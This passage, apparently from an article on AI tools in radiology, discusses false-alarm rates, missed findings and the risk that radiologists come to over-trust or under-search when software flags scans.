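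Even the time in the first row is less than a quarter of the 138 seconds that drafts saved in the experiment by Acosta and colleagues. The greater danger is that radiologists who see a false alarm on most scans will start dismissing true alarms. Developers can lower the false alarm rate by setting the model to flag fewer scans, but then it misses more findings. The pneumothorax model in the two-week test had a false alarm rate of 0.7% and missed more than a third of the cases.

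If the software's results appeared when the scan opened, the radiologist might trust a list that omitted a nodule, just as they might trust a pre-filled report. When the results appear at the end, the radiologist finishes searching the scan before seeing them. Over months, however, radiologists will learn that the software usually warns them about nodules, and they may begin to search less carefully for them.
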